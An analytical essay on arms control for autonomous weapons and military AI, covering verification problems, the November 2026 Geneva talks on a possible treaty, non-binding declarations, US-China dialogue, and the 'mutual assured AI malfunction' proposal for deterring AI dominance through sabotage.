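In *Magnifica Humanitas and Warfare in the Age of AI* (2026), the US Conference of Catholic Bishops (USCCB) calls reducing the risk to troops a "laudable goal" but worries that weapons without soldiers make war seem less damaging than it is. It argues that leaders will go to war more readily if they expect few political and economic consequences. The danger is plausible, because voters have less reason to object when their own country's soldiers aren't dying.

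A lower threshold for using force is not always bad. A government that would not risk its soldiers to stop a massacre might send machines. Lin-Greenberg's wargames also suggested that losing a machine gives its owner less reason to retaliate than losing a crew. The prospect of losing soldiers also restrains some governments much more than others. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 with a largely conventional army, although its leaders had every reason to expect Russian deaths.

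Supporters of autonomous weapons also argue that machines could spare civilians. Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, pointed out that a robot feels neither panic nor revenge, and that it can wait to be shot at before firing because it has no life to lose. Scheffer, the first US ambassador-at-large for war crimes issues, broadly welcomes the encyclical in *The Pope’s Mandate on AI Is a Moral Safeguard for Our Times*, but imagines a weapon that might one day distinguish civilians from soldiers in its final seconds and change course. But a weapon that performs well on a test range may still fail among people who dress and behave unpredictably.

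Software that calls off an attack is much easier to justify than software that starts one. If it wrongly spares a soldier, the attacker may get another chance, but killing a civilian by mistake can't be undone. A rule could let machines cancel attacks without letting them choose new targets. Scheffer's weapon would go beyond what that rule allows if it could pick another target after turning away from the civilians.

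Civilian deaths also depend on the number of strikes, not just the accuracy of each one. Suppose 1,000 strikes kill 400 civilians. If AI halves the deaths per strike but enables the military to carry out 3,000 strikes, 600 civilians die. The more precise system would save lives only if the number of strikes less than doubled.

The argument that military AI makes it easier to start a war doesn't help Ukraine, which is already at war. Leo still recognises a right to self-defence, and Scheffer writes that few would deny high-tech drones to a nation fighting for survival. That right covers the decision to fight, but just war theory has always limited the means as well. A Ukrainian pilot who selects a vehicle and lets software steer the drone for the last 500 metres has made the lethal decision himself. If the drone loses its link and searches for a target alone, the pilot has not made that decision,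 and Leo's rule would forbid the attack even though obeying it might cost Ukrainian lives. A government could reduce this conflict between the rule and Ukraine's defence by letting such drones attack only armoured vehicles in areas without civilians, but there would still be people inside the vehicles.

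## Attempts at agreed limits, and why states resist them

If only one side obeys Leo's rule, it may lose soldiers to an enemy that ignores it. An agreement could remove that disadvantage by binding the enemy too. Governments have discussed limits on autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, and in November 2026 they met there to decide whether to start negotiating a treaty.

### What an agreement has to do

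To interrupt a build-up, an agreement has to define what it limits, let each side detect cheating in time to respond, and leave nobody worse off for complying. Some nuclear treaties came close to meeting these conditions. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) explain that inspectors could tell the missiles apart by measuring neutrons, because they carried different sets of warheads. Experts from both sides could check such a measurement. Neural networks have no equivalent test, because researchers who study their inner workings do not yet have methods that the whole field would accept as proof.

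States disagree even about how to define the weapons under discussion. Reaching Critical Will lists China, India, Israel, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Ukraine and the United States among those that want to keep the word "lethal" in the name. A treaty on lethal weapons might not cover a drone whose owner says it only targets radars. In a 2022 working paper, China described a much narrower group of unacceptable weapons that, among other features, nobody could stop once they had started. Few armies want such a weapon, so a ban would restrict them little.

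Software also makes it hard to detect cheating in time. Suppose inspectors visit every 90 days. They would see a missile silo that takes a year to build before it was finished. But a state could install forbidden targeting software the night after a visit, use it for nearly three months, and restore the legal version just before the next visit.

More intrusive inspections would catch more cheating, but they could leave an honest state worse off. An inspector who took home a copy of a drone's recognition software could test it on pictures of his own country's tanks until he found a paint scheme it failed to recognize. Inspectors could instead test the software on a sealed computer that revealed only whether it had passed. But Fujimoto and Benz point out that no computing system exists that all the governments involved would trust for this.

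The problem of limiting military AI has been compared to that of enforcing the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which has no formal verification system. Both governments and private companies do biological research, the skills have spread around the world, and the same laboratory can make vaccines or weapons. The Soviet Union joined the convention and then secretly expanded its germ-weapons programme. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system, partly to protect its companies' trade secrets.

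Fujimoto and Benz suggest limiting the computing power that armed forces use for AI, because inspectors could measure it. They expect computing power to track danger more closely in military systems than in AI generally, but present this as a hypothesis to test. A state could evade the limit by training a model in a civilian data centre and giving its army a copy. A cap on large data centres would also hardly affect the guidance modules on Ukraine's drones once their software had been trained, because they run on small onboard computers.

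The paper goes too far when it claims that no arms-control agreement would be enforceable if armed forces used today's language models to help make decisions. Satellites can count missile silos regardless of what software a country's leaders use. A limit on long-range drones or launchers could likewise slow a build-up, though it would not settle how much machines may decide.

Fujimoto and Benz concede that formal limits on AI may be premature. Private companies lead AI development, and the technology can change faster than diplomats can negotiate. In the meantime, they recommend confidence-building measures, which reduce suspicion through openness and cooperation without capping military forces.

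### Rival plans for the Geneva talks

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. Even if each party had only a 1% chance of objecting, independently of the others, a proposal would pass 28% of the time.

The previous review conference, in December 2021, had already disappointed supporters of a treaty. Speaking there for sixteen states, including Germany, Brazil and South Africa, Switzerland said that the outcome of the experts' work had "disappointed us deeply", according to the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs (2021). In 2023 the parties told the experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to the United Nations (2025). That wording let governments work on a text without agreeing that it would bind them.

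The experts' final report of September 2026 was weaker than many governments wanted. RBC-Ukraine reports that American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours amending the draft and removed a requirement for a person to check targets chosen by AI before a strike. According to a column in OhmyNews, a South Korean news site, the Red Cross complained that a proposal to ban unpredictable weapons had disappeared despite overwhelming support.

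Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted the review conference to open formal negotiations. The United States circulated a different plan on 4 November. The table compares the two plans with the result, using details from OhmyNews and from Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

| | Seven states | United States | Adopted on 21 November |
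|---|---|---|---|
| **Task** | Negotiate a new protocol | Continue expert discussions | "Elaborate" an instrument |
| **Timetable** | 25 days of talks in 2027 | 10 days a year, with a draft in 2029 and a final report in 2031 | Two years |
| **Legal force** | Binding | Not binding | Undecided; the experts will make a recommendation |

Supporters of negotiations had large majorities in the UN General Assembly. In 2025 the Assembly passed a resolution on autonomous weapons with 164 votes in favour, while the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea, Belarus and Burundi voted against. OhmyNews notes that the United States had supported such resolutions in 2023 and 2024. In October 2026 a General Assembly committee called for negotiations by 163 votes to 5, with nine abstentions, including China's. All the earlier opponents except Burundi voted no again, according to The Straits Times' *Russia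 plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*.

These votes overstate support for a treaty, because General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding. South Korea voted for the 2025 resolution but favoured a non-binding document in Geneva. About 100 states wanted binding rules. By August, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026), just over 70 had said they were ready to negotiate from the experts' text.

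In a joint appeal in August, quoted by Silverman, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and Red Cross president Mirjana Spoljaric warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line" by letting machines target humans autonomously. They called the conference the clearest path to a binding agreement. The Red Cross wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict the rest. Leo XIV went further on 30 October, urging the states to take concrete steps towards banning lethal autonomous weapons.

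### Five days and a night in Geneva

The conference opened on Monday, 16 November, and stalled before noon. Russia rejected an agenda that let observers, including the European Union and campaign groups, join the debate. It complained that the EU had used earlier meetings to condemn the invasion of Ukraine. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference, suspended the session and spent the rest of the day trying to resolve the dispute.

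Delegates eventually agreed that observers would speak only after every state party had finished, and that the UN would not broadcast the proceedings. Much of the week took place in closed sessions. The meeting was still an improvement on the parties' previous annual meeting, which skipped its general debate and lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*.

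The talks were due to end on Friday but ran over. HeadTopics' *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus*, which carries a report by the news agency AFP, describes delegates crowding around Russia's representative during a break. Fifteen delegates later held talks on a staircase. A draft from Friday night proposed negotiating a "framework protocol" that would mainly write down how existing humanitarian law applies to these weapons, and might add new rules where appropriate.

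Thöni said that some delegations had objected even to the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. English-language reports also give the verb as "elaborate". The parties reached agreement shortly before 5 a.m. on Saturday, 21 November. The experts now have two years to develop an instrument by consensus and to recommend whether it should be a binding protocol.

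The Swiss foreign ministry called this "a significant step forward" (release reproduced in Ziegler 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". Since 2023, the experts have moved from drafting elements of an instrument to drafting the instrument itself, and they have two years instead of the five that Washington proposed. But a state that opposes a treaty gave up very little by agreeing, because it can still object in 2028.

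Reports differ on who prevented a stronger result. One diplomat told AFP that a single delegation was actively opposing negotiations, and others told the Guardian that Russia had stalled on purpose while the Americans looked for a compromise. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, names the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said that "nobody's innocent" and suggested that other countries were behind Russia. These accounts are compatible if several governments disliked the proposal and were content to let Russia take the blame. Outsiders cannot easily check this because the decisive talks took place behind closed doors.

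### The case against a binding treaty

The American paper of 4 November argues that nobody has established a need for new prohibitions, that existing humanitarian law is sufficient, and that autonomous functions can reduce harm to civilians. It also warns that a treaty accepted by only some states would fragment the law. The OhmyNews columnist who summarises these arguments calls some of them sophistry, so the paper itself may make them more persuasively. The position predates the Trump administration. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that American diplomats planned to promote voluntary restraint in Geneva, a week after 33 countries in the Americas had called for a binding instrument.

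Humanitarian law already forbids attacks on civilians with any weapon. But it does not specify how long a machine may search for targets alone, or how well its user must be able to predict what it will hit. Governments that agree on the law can therefore disagree about almost every weapon. The argument that autonomy may spare civilians is a good reason not to ban every autonomous function, but it does little to justify weapons whose behaviour nobody can predict.

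The warning about fragmentation is stronger, because if a hundred states renounced a weapon and the largest military powers kept it, those powers would have little reason to slow their own build-ups. However, the United States helped create this problem by opposing a treaty that would bind everyone.

Russia also says existing law is enough, according to the Russian news site The Insider. Campaigners suspect Russia wanted to avoid criticism of its alleged use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine. A government at war has another reason to resist, since a new rule could take effect while its soldiers still depended on the weapon.

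Several of Washington's allies want non-binding rules. According to the Guardian's account, relayed by Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey, all of which develop AI weapons, opposed a binding law. The same account describes European and NATO states in general as supporting or open to a new protocol, so it is hard to tell how firm these positions were. Ukraine was among those open to a protocol, even though it relies on guided drones. It may have expected a rule on human control to change little for it, since its defence ministry already says that a person decides on each strike.

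China expressed openness too, although it had abstained in October. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, of the French Institute of International Relations, calls its position a "carefully cultivated ambiguity". China's narrow definition would let it support a treaty and still build most of what it wants. As long as Russia and the United States block negotiations, China also gives up nothing by expressing openness.

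### Treaties made without the largest powers

Supporters of a ban could leave the convention and negotiate elsewhere, as others did for landmines and cluster munitions. After the Geneva talks failed to ban anti-personnel mines in 1996, Canada gathered willing governments, which signed a ban in Ottawa in December 1997. At the 2006 review conference, according to the United Nations record, Austria regretted that five years of work on other kinds of mines had produced no protocol. Norway began separate talks on cluster munitions, which are bombs and shells that scatter many smaller explosives, and governments adopted a ban in 2008. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch used such precedents to argue that states can agree on a treaty in 15 months.

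The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel have joined neither the landmine treaty nor the cluster bomb treaty. The bans still had some influence in countries that did not join. Textron, the last American maker of cluster bombs, announced in 2016 that it would stop producing them, partly because of the political climate. Members of the landmine treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines.

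The war in Ukraine showed that these gains are fragile. Russia has used both landmines and cluster munitions there, and in 2023 the United States began sending cluster munitions to Ukraine. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, have since left the landmine treaty. Their governments concluded that complying put them at a disadvantage against Russia, which had never joined.

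A ban on autonomous weapons could face the same trouble sooner. In 1997 many armies regarded landmines as old and replaceable, whereas today's armies expect autonomy to become more valuable. Campaigners would also find it harder to shame a government that broke the ban, because mines stay in the ground as evidence, while a wrecked drone may not show whether a pilot or its software chose the target.

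In 1995 the convention's parties banned laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them widely. The United States, Russia and China all accepted the ban. They gave up little, because their armies could still use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs. A ban on autonomous weapons that nobody can predict or switch off might win their support for the same reason, but it would not restrict most of the current build-up.

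### Declarations and talks between rivals

Governments have also tried promises without legal force. The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which produce statements of principle for governments to endorse. Support from the leading powers has declined:

| Summit | States endorsing the statement | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
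| The Hague, 2023 | More than 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | About 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, 2026 | 35 of 85 attending | No | No |

Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine were among the 35 states in Spain. Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, said there that governments faced a prisoner's dilemma over such limits. Voluntary principles can help armies that want to test their weapons properly, but they do little to reassure a rival, who cannot check whether anyone follows them.

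The United States and China have made more progress on nuclear weapons. On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use them. The statement doesn't provide for inspections or penalties, and a secret automatic launch system might escape notice for years. But each country gains if the other keeps its promise, because a software error in one country could destroy cities in the other. Fujimoto and Benz suggest more broadly that states should insist on human control in their adversaries' forces, arguing that even hostile officers are less dangerous than a machine without human compassion.

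After Trump met Xi in September 2026, Washington announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported. Beijing called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The channel could be useful soon, because two governments can report accidents to each other without agreeing on any limits. A ship's commander who has just lost a crew to a malfunctioning drone needs to hear quickly that nobody ordered the attack. He also has to believe it, but Fujimoto and Benz warn that a government may be unable to explain why its model failed or promise that it will not fail again.

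Trump and Xi met again at the Asia-Pacific summit during the week of the Geneva talks. American officials said the two had discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons. The United States still declined a binding treaty, so for now the two countries' understanding consists of conversations and a promise about nuclear launch.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Some strategists propose using threats to restrain the development of the most advanced AI. *Superintelligence Strategy*, the 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, calls its proposal "mutual assured AI malfunction". If a state seemed about to gain lasting dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might corrupt its software with a cyberattack and, if that failed, bomb its data centres. Each state would know this and so, in theory, would not try to gain such dominance.

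Fujimoto and Benz call the idea a prominent example of military AI arms control. But it has no inspectors and no agreed definition of what is forbidden, so each state would decide alone when a rival had gone too far. The name recalls the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, in which both sides had a second-strike capability. Under mutual assured destruction, a state retaliates after an attack that it can hardly mistake, whereas sabotage has to come before the danger arrives, based on intelligence about a rival's research.

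The obvious objection is that sabotage could start a war. Suppose that a state would lose 100 units if a rival became dominant and 500 units in a war, and that sabotage works 60% of the time. If sabotage has a 5% chance of starting a war, the expected loss from war is 25 units, and sabotage is worthwhile when the state thinks the rival is more than 42% likely to achieve dominance. If the chance of war is 15%, the expected loss is 75 units, and sabotage is never worthwhile. The rival can make the same calculation, so a threat is also hard to believe if carrying it out would probably lead to war.

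Defenders of the idea can point out that covert sabotage does not always provoke a war. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010. Iran did not respond with open war, but it replaced the machines and kept enriching uranium. When Israel bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, a twelve-day war followed. Iran had no nuclear weapons, whereas the United States and China could each answer an attack on their data centres with a nuclear strike.

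The threat of sabotage could also encourage the behaviour it is supposed to prevent. A government that expected sabotage might hide its data centres, spread them out or rush to finish training its model. It could then store copies of the model where no saboteur would find them, so its rivals would have to strike early, when they knew least about what it was building.
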